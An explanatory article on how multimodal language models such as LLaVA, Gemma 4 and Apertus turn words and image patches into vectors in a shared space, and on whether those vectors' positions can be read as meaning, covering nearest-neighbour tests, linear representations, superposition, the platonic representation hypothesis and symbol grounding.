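# Words and image patches in one embedding space, and whether their positions can be read

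## How words and image patches become vectors in one model

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that takes text and pictures in a single sequence and processes both with the same layers. Chatbots that answer questions about photographs run on networks of this kind. The network represents every word and every piece of the picture as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A list of 4,096 numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers ask which points lie close together and whether a point's position shows what the network has encoded about that part of the picture. Every word piece starts from its own fixed point, which makes these points obvious landmarks for text, but most models have no such set of fixed points for pictures.

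### From a word to a vector and back

Before text reaches a language model, a program called the tokenizer splits it into text tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Vicuna, the language model inside the LLaVA systems described below, has a vocabulary of 32,000 text tokens. Newer vocabularies are larger. The one in Google's Gemma 4 has 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Each text token has a number that identifies its row in the embedding table, a matrix with one learned vector for each text token. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, a row holds 4,096 numbers. The row for "dog" is the same in every sentence, whether it is about a pet or a hot dog.

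Context comes in through the layers, of which this Vicuna has 32. Each layer has an attention step, which brings information from other positions in the sequence to the current one, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position on its own. Both steps add their output to the vector already there. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, write the update as

Hₗ₊₁ = Hₗ + fₗ₊₁(Hₗ)

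where Hₗ holds the vectors at all positions after layer l, and f stands for everything the next layer does. The running sum at one position is its residual stream. The starting vector stays in the sum as one term, though 32 layers of additions can swamp it.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every text token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. For example, after "the dog", the final vector at the position of "dog" should give a high score to "barked" and not to "dog". A text vector therefore represents the current token at first and predicts the next one by the last layer, and a method that labels hidden vectors with words may pick up either. Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but Vicuna uses separate ones.

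### One patch through LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5. The model is old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use it as a test subject because its construction is simple. It joins a ready-made vision encoder (CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions) to a ready-made language model (Vicuna) through a small map called the projector.

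Suppose the picture shows a dog on a sofa. The system resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. Every pixel has three colour values, so the patch that contains the dog's ear is a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

The encoder is also a transformer, but vision transformers lack a dictionary-style embedding or unembedding matrix, as Joseph explains in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. They flatten each patch and pass it through a learned linear map. The encoder's 24 layers then process all the patches together, and each patch can attend to every other. Near the end of these layers, the ear patch has become a vector of 1,024 numbers, a size that *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives in its summary of the architecture. By then the vector can hold information from the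 whole picture, so an image token's content need not come only from its own position on the grid.

The projector takes the 1,024 numbers and returns 4,096, the width of Vicuna's word vectors. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes it as a two-layer perceptron with a GELU, a smooth bend applied to each number between two matrix multiplications. Leaving out the constant terms, the image token p is

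p = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · v)

where v is the encoder's output for the patch. The first LLaVA, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, had a single matrix at this point, p = W · v. The second layer improved matters only a little. When Liu and colleagues made the change, accuracy on GQA, a set of short questions about scenes, went from 46.8 to 47.3, and the score on MM-Vet, a broader test graded by GPT-4, went from 26.3 to 27.8. A single matrix can rotate and stretch the encoder's space but cannot bend it. That it did almost as well suggests that CLIP had already arranged much of what the language model needed in a simple form.

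The user's question takes the other route. The tokenizer splits "What is the dog doing?" into text tokens and the embedding table supplies their rows. The model then lines up both kinds of vector in one sequence, which *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) writes as

X = [E_A ; E_T]

with the 576 image tokens in E_A and the M text tokens in E_T. The result is a table of 576 + M rows and 4,096 columns, and from here on the same 32 layers apply to every row.

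The order of the rows matters for interpreting them, because attention in Vicuna lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The standard format puts the question after the image, and Kitano and colleagues point out that text after the image has no effect on the image-token vectors at any layer. For example, the vector for the dog's ear at layer 20 is the same whether the user asks about the dog or the sofa.

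At each position, a text token has 32,000 possible vectors, while an image token has no useful limit. With 256 brightness levels per colour value, a patch can take about 10^1416 different forms, and the encoder's output also depends on the other 575 patches. The projector is also continuous, so if the ear gets slightly brighter, its vector moves slightly, and it doesn't have to match any word's vector.

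In the first LLaVA, the projector multiplies a 1,024-number vector by one matrix, so image tokens fill at most 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions. The word vectors almost certainly span more dimensions than that, in which case most words have no exact match among the possible image tokens. The two-layer projector curves the surface that image tokens lie on but doesn't give it more dimensions. An image token can still lie close to a word vector, so the remaining question is how close.

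It is also unclear which word a patch should match. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

### The training loss

In adapter-based models, which are language models that gained sight through an added encoder and projector, training scores only the text that the model should produce. For a picture with a caption or an answer y the loss is

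L = − Σ log p(yₜ | image, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over the tokens of the answer. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, give this formula for captions, and Liu and colleagues use the same objective for conversations. If the correct next word is "dog" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to bring the total down.

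Liu and colleagues train their model in two stages. In the first, they train only the projector, on 595,000 captioned pictures, and keep the encoder and the language model frozen. In the second, they train the projector and the language model together and keep the encoder frozen. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same two stages, with 558,000 examples in the first and 665,000 in the second.

The formula contains no term that compares an image token with a word vector. An image token affects the loss only when a later text position draws on it through attention and the probability of the right word changes. Two sets of image tokens that lead to the same answer probabilities therefore have the same loss, wherever they lie in the space. Many such sets can exist, because one picture supplies 576 × 4,096 numbers, or about 2.4 million, while a ten-word caption constrains them only through the probabilities of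 its few tokens. The later text positions can also get the word "dog" from anywhere among the image tokens, even if it can't be recovered from the patches that show the dog.

The unembedding matrix can be applied to any final vector, so image positions also produce next-token scores, but the loss does not include them. If the highest-scoring tokens turn out to describe what is in the patch, that is a by-product of training. *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (2025) addresses this omission by proposing training targets for the image content as well.

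Training still puts some pressure on image vectors to resemble words, though only indirectly. During the first stage the language model is frozen, and its layers have only processed text. The projector has to produce vectors that those layers can use, and vectors that resemble words, or words in context, are natural candidates. The second stage reduces this pressure because the layers can adapt to the image tokens they receive. Descriptions of LLaVA often claim more than this. *X-LLaVA* describes the projector as converting images into "a word embedding format". Liu and colleagues write in one sentence that the features "can be aligned" with the word embeddings and in the next that the stage amounts to training a "compatible visual tokenizer". The loss measures only compatibility, so image and text vectors can remain separate, as researchers have often observed.

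### Raw patches without an encoder

Some models have no vision encoder. The start-up Adept released an early example, Fuyu-8B, in October 2023. The *Fuyu-8B Model Card* describes an ordinary transformer in which one linear map projects each image patch directly into the first layer, bypassing the embedding lookup. The patches are fed in row by row, with a special newline token after each row so that the model can infer the image's shape.

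The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 takes the same approach. It starts from squares of 48 by 48 pixels, each with 6,912 colour values, and uses a matrix multiplication instead of an encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives the size of this step as 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million for the encoder in the larger Gemma models. The model then adds a vector for the patch's row and column and normalises the result. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) reports that the model also normalises the values before the multiplication. The first layer receives a vector of 3,840 numbers for each patch.

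A linear map from pixels can recognise very little. If someone averages a picture of a dog with a picture of a cushion, the vector for each blended patch falls exactly halfway between the two original vectors, although Gemma's normalisation steps disturb this a little. Whether a patch shows fur or fabric depends on edges and textures that a weighted sum of brightness values does not isolate. So in a model like Fuyu, the image token at the input describes light and colour, and anything resembling a word that appears later comes from the transformer's layers.

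Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, looked for the point where this happens. They ran 797 photographs through Gemma 4 12B with no caption, with the right caption and with wrong captions. In this model the text comes before the picture, so the image tokens could have drawn on the captions from the first layer. The researchers compared the image-token vectors across these conditions using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same items. The score stayed close to 1 up to layer 12 of 48 and then fell quickly. In a second experiment, they passed text, picture and sound through the early layers separately and joined them further up. Accuracy on questions that require all three stayed the same. They conclude that the early layers have taken over the encoder's job. The experiments show that those layers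 make little use of the accompanying text, but not how word-like the vectors have become by layer 12, since a network can recognise a dog without a caption.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that replacing a standard vision encoder with a single linear projection hurt performance, most of all on questions about charts and text inside images. It also tested a four-layer patch network modelled on Inkling, a model family from Thinking Machines Lab. That network helped only when it represented a higher-resolution image with the same number of image tokens.

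### Codebooks that make patches discrete

A third construction gives pictures a finite list of their own. It relies on vector quantisation, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a learned table, the codebook. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) set out the version on which later image tokenizers build. An encoder turns each patch into a vector h. The system then picks the code k whose vector e lies closest, a step that *Unsupervised acoustic unit discovery for speech synthesis using discrete latent-variable neural networks* (2019) writes as

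k = argminⱼ ‖h − eⱼ‖²

A toy codebook might have three entries, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). If the encoder outputs h = (0.8, 0.3) for a patch, the squared distances from h to the entries are 0.73, 0.13 and 3.53, so the patch becomes code 2, the nearest entry. The code does not record where h was relative to that entry.

To make the codes useful, a decoder learns to rebuild the picture from them. Choosing the nearest entry is a jump, however, and has no gradient, the slope that training needs in order to know which way to adjust the weights. The method gets around this by copying the gradient from the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output. The codebook gets no training signal that way, so two further terms are necessary. In the notation of the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), slightly simplified, they are

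‖sg(h) − e‖² + β ‖h − sg(e)‖²

where sg means "treat this as a constant". The first term pulls the chosen code towards the encoder outputs that it stands for. The second, with a weight β, keeps the encoder's output from wandering away from the code.

Meta's Chameleon models, the Emu3 models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Apertus 1.5, an open model from a group of Swiss public institutions, use codebooks of this general kind. The sizes below come from *MoMa* (2024) for Chameleon, *Emu3* (2024) and *Emu3.5* (2025) for the two Emu models, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) for Apertus.

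| Model | Pixels behind one code | Codes for a 512 × 512 image | Codebook entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 16 × 16 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Emu3 | 8 × 8 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Emu3.5 | 16 × 16 | 1,024 | 131,072 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 16 × 16 | 1,024 | 131,072 |

The language model receives only the code's number, not the codebook vector, which has 256 values in Apertus. That number selects a row in the embedding table, just as a text token's number does. Xu and colleagues add 131,072 rows for image codes to a table that already had 131,072 for text. The new rows start at random values and change during training. To the model, the team says, a picture is like "a text document in a language it has not seen before".

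This gives image tokens fixed starting points, but a code such as number 70,000 has no spelling, so a person can find out what it stands for only by looking at the patches that produce it. How much meaning a single code could carry depends on how its developers trained the tokenizer. Apertus 1.5 uses the image tokenizer from Emu3.5, which Xu and colleagues describe as trained only to reconstruct pixels. *Emu3.5*, however, reports an additional training signal from SigLIP, an encoder that learned from pictures and their captions. Small numerical differences can also change the codes. When the Apertus team ran the tokenizer in lower-precision arithmetic, 7% of them changed.

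Codebook models have a different training loss, because they can be trained to predict image codes like any other token. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes how Chameleon can generate 1,024 image codes in a row, which a decoder then turns into a picture. The vector at an image position is used to predict the next image code. Apertus 1.5 is trained to predict image codes only in its first stage, partly on pictures without any text. From the second stage on, only text counts towards the loss, and the released model's unembedding matrix covers only text tokens. Decoding its image positions into words therefore calls for caution, because they were first trained to predict image codes that the model can no longer output.

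### Features that arrive at later layers

In all the designs so far, everything the model receives about the picture enters at the bottom of the stack. *DeepStack* (2024) broke with this by adding further visual vectors to the residual stream at later layers. Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, adopted the idea. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a two-layer projector merges each 2 by 2 block of encoder features into one image token, and additional projectors take features from several depths of the encoder and feed them into corresponding layers of the language model. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, specify that these are early layers. At an image position the sum becomes

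hₗ ← hₗ + pₗ

where pₗ is the extra visual vector for layer l.

The name "DeepStack" refers to different designs in different models. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the original design with Qwen3-VL and IBM's Granite. In the original, the first entry is a single view of the picture at 336 pixels, and the later entries add crops from an enlarged version, with four times as many tokens for a square photograph. In Qwen3-VL, the later entries cover the same grid with the same number of tokens and differ only in which encoder layer and projector they come from. Granite also adds encoder features at several layers without raising the input resolution.

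Qwen3-VL receives visual input after the first layer, which makes it harder to tell why its image tokens change with depth. If the vectors look more like words after a few layers than they did at the input, the language model may have changed them, or the encoder may have added more information. LLaVA-1.5 does not have this problem, since no visual input enters after the first layer.

### What open models use in 2026

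An encoder with a projector is still the dominant design, according to Harwath and colleagues. Four of the five Gemma 4 models have a vision encoder, as does Qwen3-VL. Many of these models merge neighbouring patches to save computation. InternVL3.5, for example, divides a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patches and merges every four into one, which leaves 256 image tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, an area that can easily contain parts of two objects.

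The main encoder-free models with open weights are Gemma 4 12B and Inkling. The smaller Inkling model came out on July 30, 2026, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). It uses a four-layer network to turn 40-by-40-pixel patches into vectors of 4,096 numbers. Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, continues the codebook approach.

Developers often describe their recent models as natively multimodal, meaning that the models were trained on a mix of text and images from the start. You can't tell from this label how a model turns pixels into vectors. Qwen advertises "early fusion training on multimodal tokens" for Qwen3.5, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists that model as having a vision encoder. Gemma 4 is also called natively multimodal, and in the four versions that have a vision encoder, the encoder stayed frozen throughout pre-training.

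## What it can mean to say that meaning has a location

Training does not require image tokens to lie near any word vector, so we must define what it is for a patch's vector to "mean" cat before we can test whether it does. It could mean that the vector lies near a particular point, such as the row for "cat" in the embedding table; that it extends far in a particular direction, whatever else it contains; or that it falls inside a region that cat vectors share. A vector can meet one of these definitions without meeting another, as a toy space with four dimensions shows.

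### A cat patch whose nearest word is "ing"

Suppose an embedding table has three entries and a picture supplies two image tokens.

| Vector | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| "cat" | (1, 0, 3, 0) |
| "car" | (0, 1, 3, 0) |
| "ing" (a word fragment) | (0, 0, 2, 1) |
| Cat patch | (1, 0.2, 0, 3) |
| Car patch | (0.2, 1, 0, 3) |

The first two coordinates encode the content. The third is large for every text token and the fourth is large for both patches, so these two mostly indicate whether a vector represents text or an image patch.

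The usual way to find the nearest word is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cat patch and "cat" have a dot product of 1 and lengths of 3.17 and 3.16, which gives a cosine of 0.10. "Car" has a cosine of 0.02 with the patch. The fragment "ing" has a cosine of 0.42, because the 1 in its fourth coordinate is multiplied by the patch's 3. Anyone who labels the patch with its nearest word will choose "ing", and may conclude that the model has not recognised the cat.

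We now centre the two groups separately by subtracting the average of the three text tokens from each text token, and the average of the two patches from each patch. The cat patch becomes (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) and "cat" becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0.33, −0.33). The cat patch's cosines are now 0.80 with "cat", 0 with "ing" and −0.80 with "car". The offset between the groups had hidden content that was already there. Real models have such offsets too, and some have vectors that, like "ing" here, are the nearest neighbour of almost everything.

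Centring has its own problems. The average it subtracts depends on which patches are in the group. If the picture contained only cat patches, centring would remove most of what represents the cat along with the offset. With two patches, the centred vectors are always opposites, so the neat 0.80 and −0.80 are partly a result of using such a small example. The model's layers also receive the vector with its offset, so a result after centring doesn't establish what those layers can do with the original vector.

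### How to test a point, a direction and a region

The nearest-neighbour test treats meaning as a point. It succeeds if the entries nearest to patch vectors describe those patches better than they describe random patches from other pictures, and if this holds under more than one measure of distance. It would be stronger evidence if the model's answers stayed the same when the word's vector replaced the patch's vector. Neighbours that do no better than chance count against the claim, but the toy example shows that a failure with one measure proves little. A poor match may also mean that the right text token doesn't exist. If no token describes wet fur under lamplight, the search will still return the nearest one.

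If a meaning is located along a direction, it can be read by projecting vectors onto that direction. Subtracting "car" from "cat" gives (1, −1, 0, 0), and the dot product of this difference with the cat patch is 0.8, against −0.8 for the car patch. The vectors don't need centring here because the direction has zeros in the two coordinates that separate the groups. A direction uses only part of the vector's space, so one image token can encode "cat", "wet" and "top left" along different directions. Evidence that a direction carries a meaning is stronger if, besides sorting new examples correctly, moving a vector along it changes the model's output to match. The claim fails if a direction that works for one set of examples doesn't work for another.

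A linear probe is a classifier that learns a flat boundary between vectors. Its success on the examples it was trained on means little, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can split any 4,097 vectors in general position (with no special alignments) into any two groups. A probe could therefore separate the 576 patches of one picture perfectly even if their labels had been assigned at random.

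Regions are the most permissive of the three. In the toy space, the region where the first coordinate exceeds the second contains "cat" and the cat patch and excludes both car vectors. Yet the two cat vectors lie 4.2 apart, while "cat" and "car" are only 1.4 apart, so a ball of radius 2 around "cat" would include "car" and exclude the cat patch. One can draw a boundary around any set of points after the fact, so a region claim is informative only if it restricts the shape in advance. A common restriction is convexity, which requires that any vector between two cat vectors is also a cat vector. New cat vectors outside the region would then refute the claim, as would a midpoint that the model treats as a dog.

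### The linear representation hypothesis

Most methods for interpreting hidden vectors assume that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They count 11 new papers that use the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

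Researchers had already noticed by 2013 that the step from "man" to "woman" in a space of word vectors is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". How well this works depends on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things that it can mean for a concept to be "linear". The differences between paired words can share one direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They tested 27 concepts in the unembedding matrix of LLaMA-2, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between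 paired words aligned much better than differences between random pairs. They also added the male-to-female vector to the final hidden vector for contexts such as "Long live the". As they increased the strength of the added vector, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

Their other result bears on every cosine in this field. Each score from the unembedding matrix is the dot product of a final hidden vector λ(x), for context x, and an unembedding vector γ(y), for word y. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β, and replace

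γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) → A⁻ᵀλ(x)

All next-word probabilities stay the same, so both versions have the same training loss, but the angles change. For example, the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Doubling the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halving it in every hidden vector raises the cosine between these two from 0 to 0.6 without changing the predictions. Ordinary cosine similarity may still be informative, since the training method also influences which of the equal-loss versions a model reaches, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. Similarly, the constant β means that the loss doesn't determine where the unembedding vectors are centred, since adding the same vector to all of them leaves the predictions unchanged.

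Park and colleagues propose choosing the geometry by meaning instead, so that concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it names, are at right angles. Under some assumptions, this leads to a dot product weighted by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extend the approach to categories like "animal", which have no natural opposite. They represent each category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape, which is a region in the sense above. They tested this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

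A post on the forum LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, challenges both papers, arguing that such right angles and polytopes are not distinctive. Elementary geometry supports this objection, since any four points that don't share a plane form a tetrahedron, and the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.016. Lee and colleagues cite further work showing that weighting by the inverse covariance can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular. The objection doesn't undermine the "queen" experiment, because a random direction would not produce that change.

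Other critics dispute the hypothesis itself. If it says that all features are directions, it has counterexamples, since language models place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers used in addition on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false", though it accepts that directions approximate some features well. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) replies that the circle belongs to the concept "day of the week", while each instance, such as Monday, is still a linearly separable point on it. This is correct about separability, because a straight line can cut any one corner off a heptagon. But the circle also shows that Sunday is next to Monday, which seven separate directions would not.

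If the hypothesis says only that some features are directions, nothing can refute it, because any feature that fails can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify for each claim one model, one layer, one feature, one dataset and a tolerance for error. The choice of feature alone can decide the result. In a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues also insist on distinguishing information that a probe can extract from information that the model uses, and only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

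*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Cosines are meaningful if only rotated copies of a space count as the same, but not if the copies can be made with any invertible matrix, as in Park and colleagues' argument.

### More features than dimensions

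A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 directions at right angles, and a model surely needs to distinguish more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the paper by Elhage and colleagues, showed that small networks can get around the limit by using directions that are only roughly perpendicular. This is superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the set-up as

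x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where f lists the features, x is the shorter vector that has to hold them, and f′ is the network's attempt to recover the list. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

With five features and two dimensions, the network arranged the features' arrows in a pentagon. If each arrow has a length of 1 and only feature 1 is on, the dot products with the five arrows are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes the false signals and leaves 0.69 for feature 1. Slightly longer arrows would restore that value to 1.

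When features 1 and 3 are on together, their sum points along the arrow of feature 2, which lies between them. The dot product is 0.19 for features 1 and 3 and 0.62 for feature 2, even though feature 2 is off. After the bias is applied, only feature 2 remains. The scheme works when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because such collisions are then rare.

Larger spaces can hold far more features than this one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the model must both store and recover them linearly. But superposition makes nearest-neighbour labels less reliable. An image token for a cat on a sofa in the shade may be a sum of many features, and the word nearest to that sum can be one that fits none of them.

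### Why one matrix might join two models

A single matrix worked well in the first LLaVA, which suggests that the encoder's space and the language model's were already arranged similarly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why they might be. It proposes that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Pictures and sentences are both projections of the same world, so models trained on either should come to represent that world.

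Their mathematical version concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred near each other or come from unrelated moments. In the ideal case, such a learner gives two items a and b vectors whose dot product is

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

The logarithm measures how much more often the items occur together than chance predicts. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes and sofas in 10%, chance predicts both in 1%. If both actually appear in 3%, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.1. Suppose that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence. Pictures and sentences then have the same co-occurrence statistics, and the two models produce the same dot products up to the constant c, which centring removes. Two sets of vectors with identical dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a matrix can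 map one set onto the other.

The one-to-one condition fails in practice, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A sentence can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it's hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect images and text to align only as far as their shared information allows.

The paper tests how closely existing models agree, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. It finds each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then counts how many are the same. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. The paper leaves open whether 0.16 is a strong result with noise or a weak one.

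Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) had already tried the matrix itself in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. In their method, LiMBeR, they froze the text-only language model GPT-J and a vision encoder, then trained one linear map between them on captioned pictures. They compared three encoders that had seen different amounts of language. BEIT had learned without any words, by filling in hidden parts of images. NF-ResNet had learned to sort images into named classes, and CLIP had learned to match images with full captions. The last column below gives the share of captions that named the right animal in pictures of 50 species.

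| Encoder | Caption score (NoCaps, CIDEr-D) | Question accuracy with four examples | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet, untrained | 5.0 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet | 28.5 | 39.2% | 43% |
| CLIP | 43.9 | 40.3% | 59% |

With CLIP, the single matrix did better on these captions than a comparison model that also tuned the encoder and added trainable layers to GPT-J (38.7). BEIT is more interesting because any match between its space and GPT-J's must have arisen without shared training. Its captions usually named the wrong animal, but that animal was about as closely related to the right one as in the other two encoders' mistakes. So the map preserved something like the general category "small furry animal" but not the specific animal, "squirrel". The question scores are less encouraging. GPT-J scored 37.0% with no picture, and adding BEIT's image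 tokens lowered its score.

The weakness seems to come largely from what BEIT had learned. After further training to classify images, its caption score rose to 45.3, above CLIP's. But the number of image tokens also varied, from 2 for NF-ResNet to 196 for BEIT. The results are also weak evidence about points, because training scored only the captions, as it does in LLaVA. Merullo and colleagues describe the map's outputs as soft prompts, which don't correspond to any text token.

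Later studies suggest that the agreement between separately trained models is real but coarse. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated vectors, because wider vectors resemble each other more by chance and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which picture and recomputing the scores. The correlation between alignment and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when alignment was measured by CKA, which compares the overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are near each other but not on the distances, and regard this as a refinement of the hypothesis.

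Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbourhoods match closely. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in pictures and in text fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It fell far less between two vision models or two language models. The overlap between pictures and text did stay stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items, which indicates agreement about broad categories.

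Longer captions improved alignment only up to 100–250 words. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that vision and language models organise fine detail differently, and that a lack of detail in captions explains only part of the gap. They also found that alignment levels off for recent language models that do better on reasoning tests. They cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, which found that alignment varies with how much information two kinds of data share.

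LiMBeR's results are consistent with this view, since a matrix can transfer only the structure the two spaces share. LLaVA is a favourable case because its image encoder, CLIP, was trained to match images with text.

### Whether position is enough for meaning

All these tests compare vectors with other vectors. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything if they connect only to more symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question about neural networks. They distinguish five things people call grounding and argue that the central one is reference, the link between a representation and what it is about.

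The toy space shows why position might not be enough to determine meaning. Exchanging the first two coordinates everywhere makes "cat" and "car" trade places but leaves every distance and angle in the set the same. The relations among the three text tokens therefore can't determine which vector is about cats. Adding the patch vectors doesn't help, because they trade places too. The fact that one of the patches came from a photograph of a cat does determine it.

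*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), by Piantadosi and Hill, gives the best-known reply. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) summarises their view as the claim that the relations among concepts constitute their meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds their supporting examples of justice, prime numbers and quarks, which people do not perceive directly but still have meaningful words for. A defender of this view could also say that the toy vocabulary is too small. Once it includes "purr", "fur" and "petrol", cats and cars no longer have interchangeable positions. That makes an accidental symmetry unlikely in a real model, but someone who thinks that meaning requires reference will answer that even a unique position does not make a word refer to anything.

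A link between words and the world need not depend on images. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that uses his name, and that language models may inherit reference in the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes this argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise argue that some text-trained models, especially those fine-tuned on human feedback, have the right causal and historical relations to the world. They consider multimodality neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so giving a language model image tokens would not by itself determine whether its words refer to anything.

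Researchers can do much of the work on legibility without answering this question. A researcher can check whether "cat" is a correct label for a patch's vector by looking at the picture, so she supplies the link between the vector and the world herself.

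## Experiments with points that correspond to no word

An image token usually matches no row of the embedding table. A model trained only on text never receives such a vector during training, but its layers can process any list of numbers of the right length. Several researchers have therefore given text-only models artificial vectors. Because these experiments involve no picture or encoder, they show how much information a language model can extract from a vector's position alone.

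### Asking GPT-J to define a random point

*Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, described experiments with GPT-J, the text-only model that Merullo and colleagues had joined to image encoders. GPT-J's embedding table holds 50,257 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and nearly all of them have a length close to 2. The vectors' average lies 1.718 from the origin, and all but about 1,500 of the vectors lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from that average.

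The work grew out of a study of spelling. Linear probes had found 26 directions, one for each letter, that identified a token's first letter with 98% success. Subtracting enough of the I direction from the embedding of "icon" stopped GPT-J from answering that the word starts with I, but the model could usually still define the word. GPT-J still defined "hatred" as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" after a moderate amount of the H direction was subtracted. After a larger subtraction, it defined the word as "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Subtracting random directions had much the same effect, so the change in definition did not depend on spelling.

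mwatkins picked 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the average and inserted them one at a time into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is". The resulting definitions changed with distance.

| Distance from the average | Common definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | Members of groups and organisations |
| 1 (where the words are) | Mostly group members, also power, states of being, being able to do something |
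| About 2 to 200 | Small, round, flat or pointed things, holes, cloth, metal, animals, royalty |
| Over 500 | Mostly members of a group with a common characteristic |

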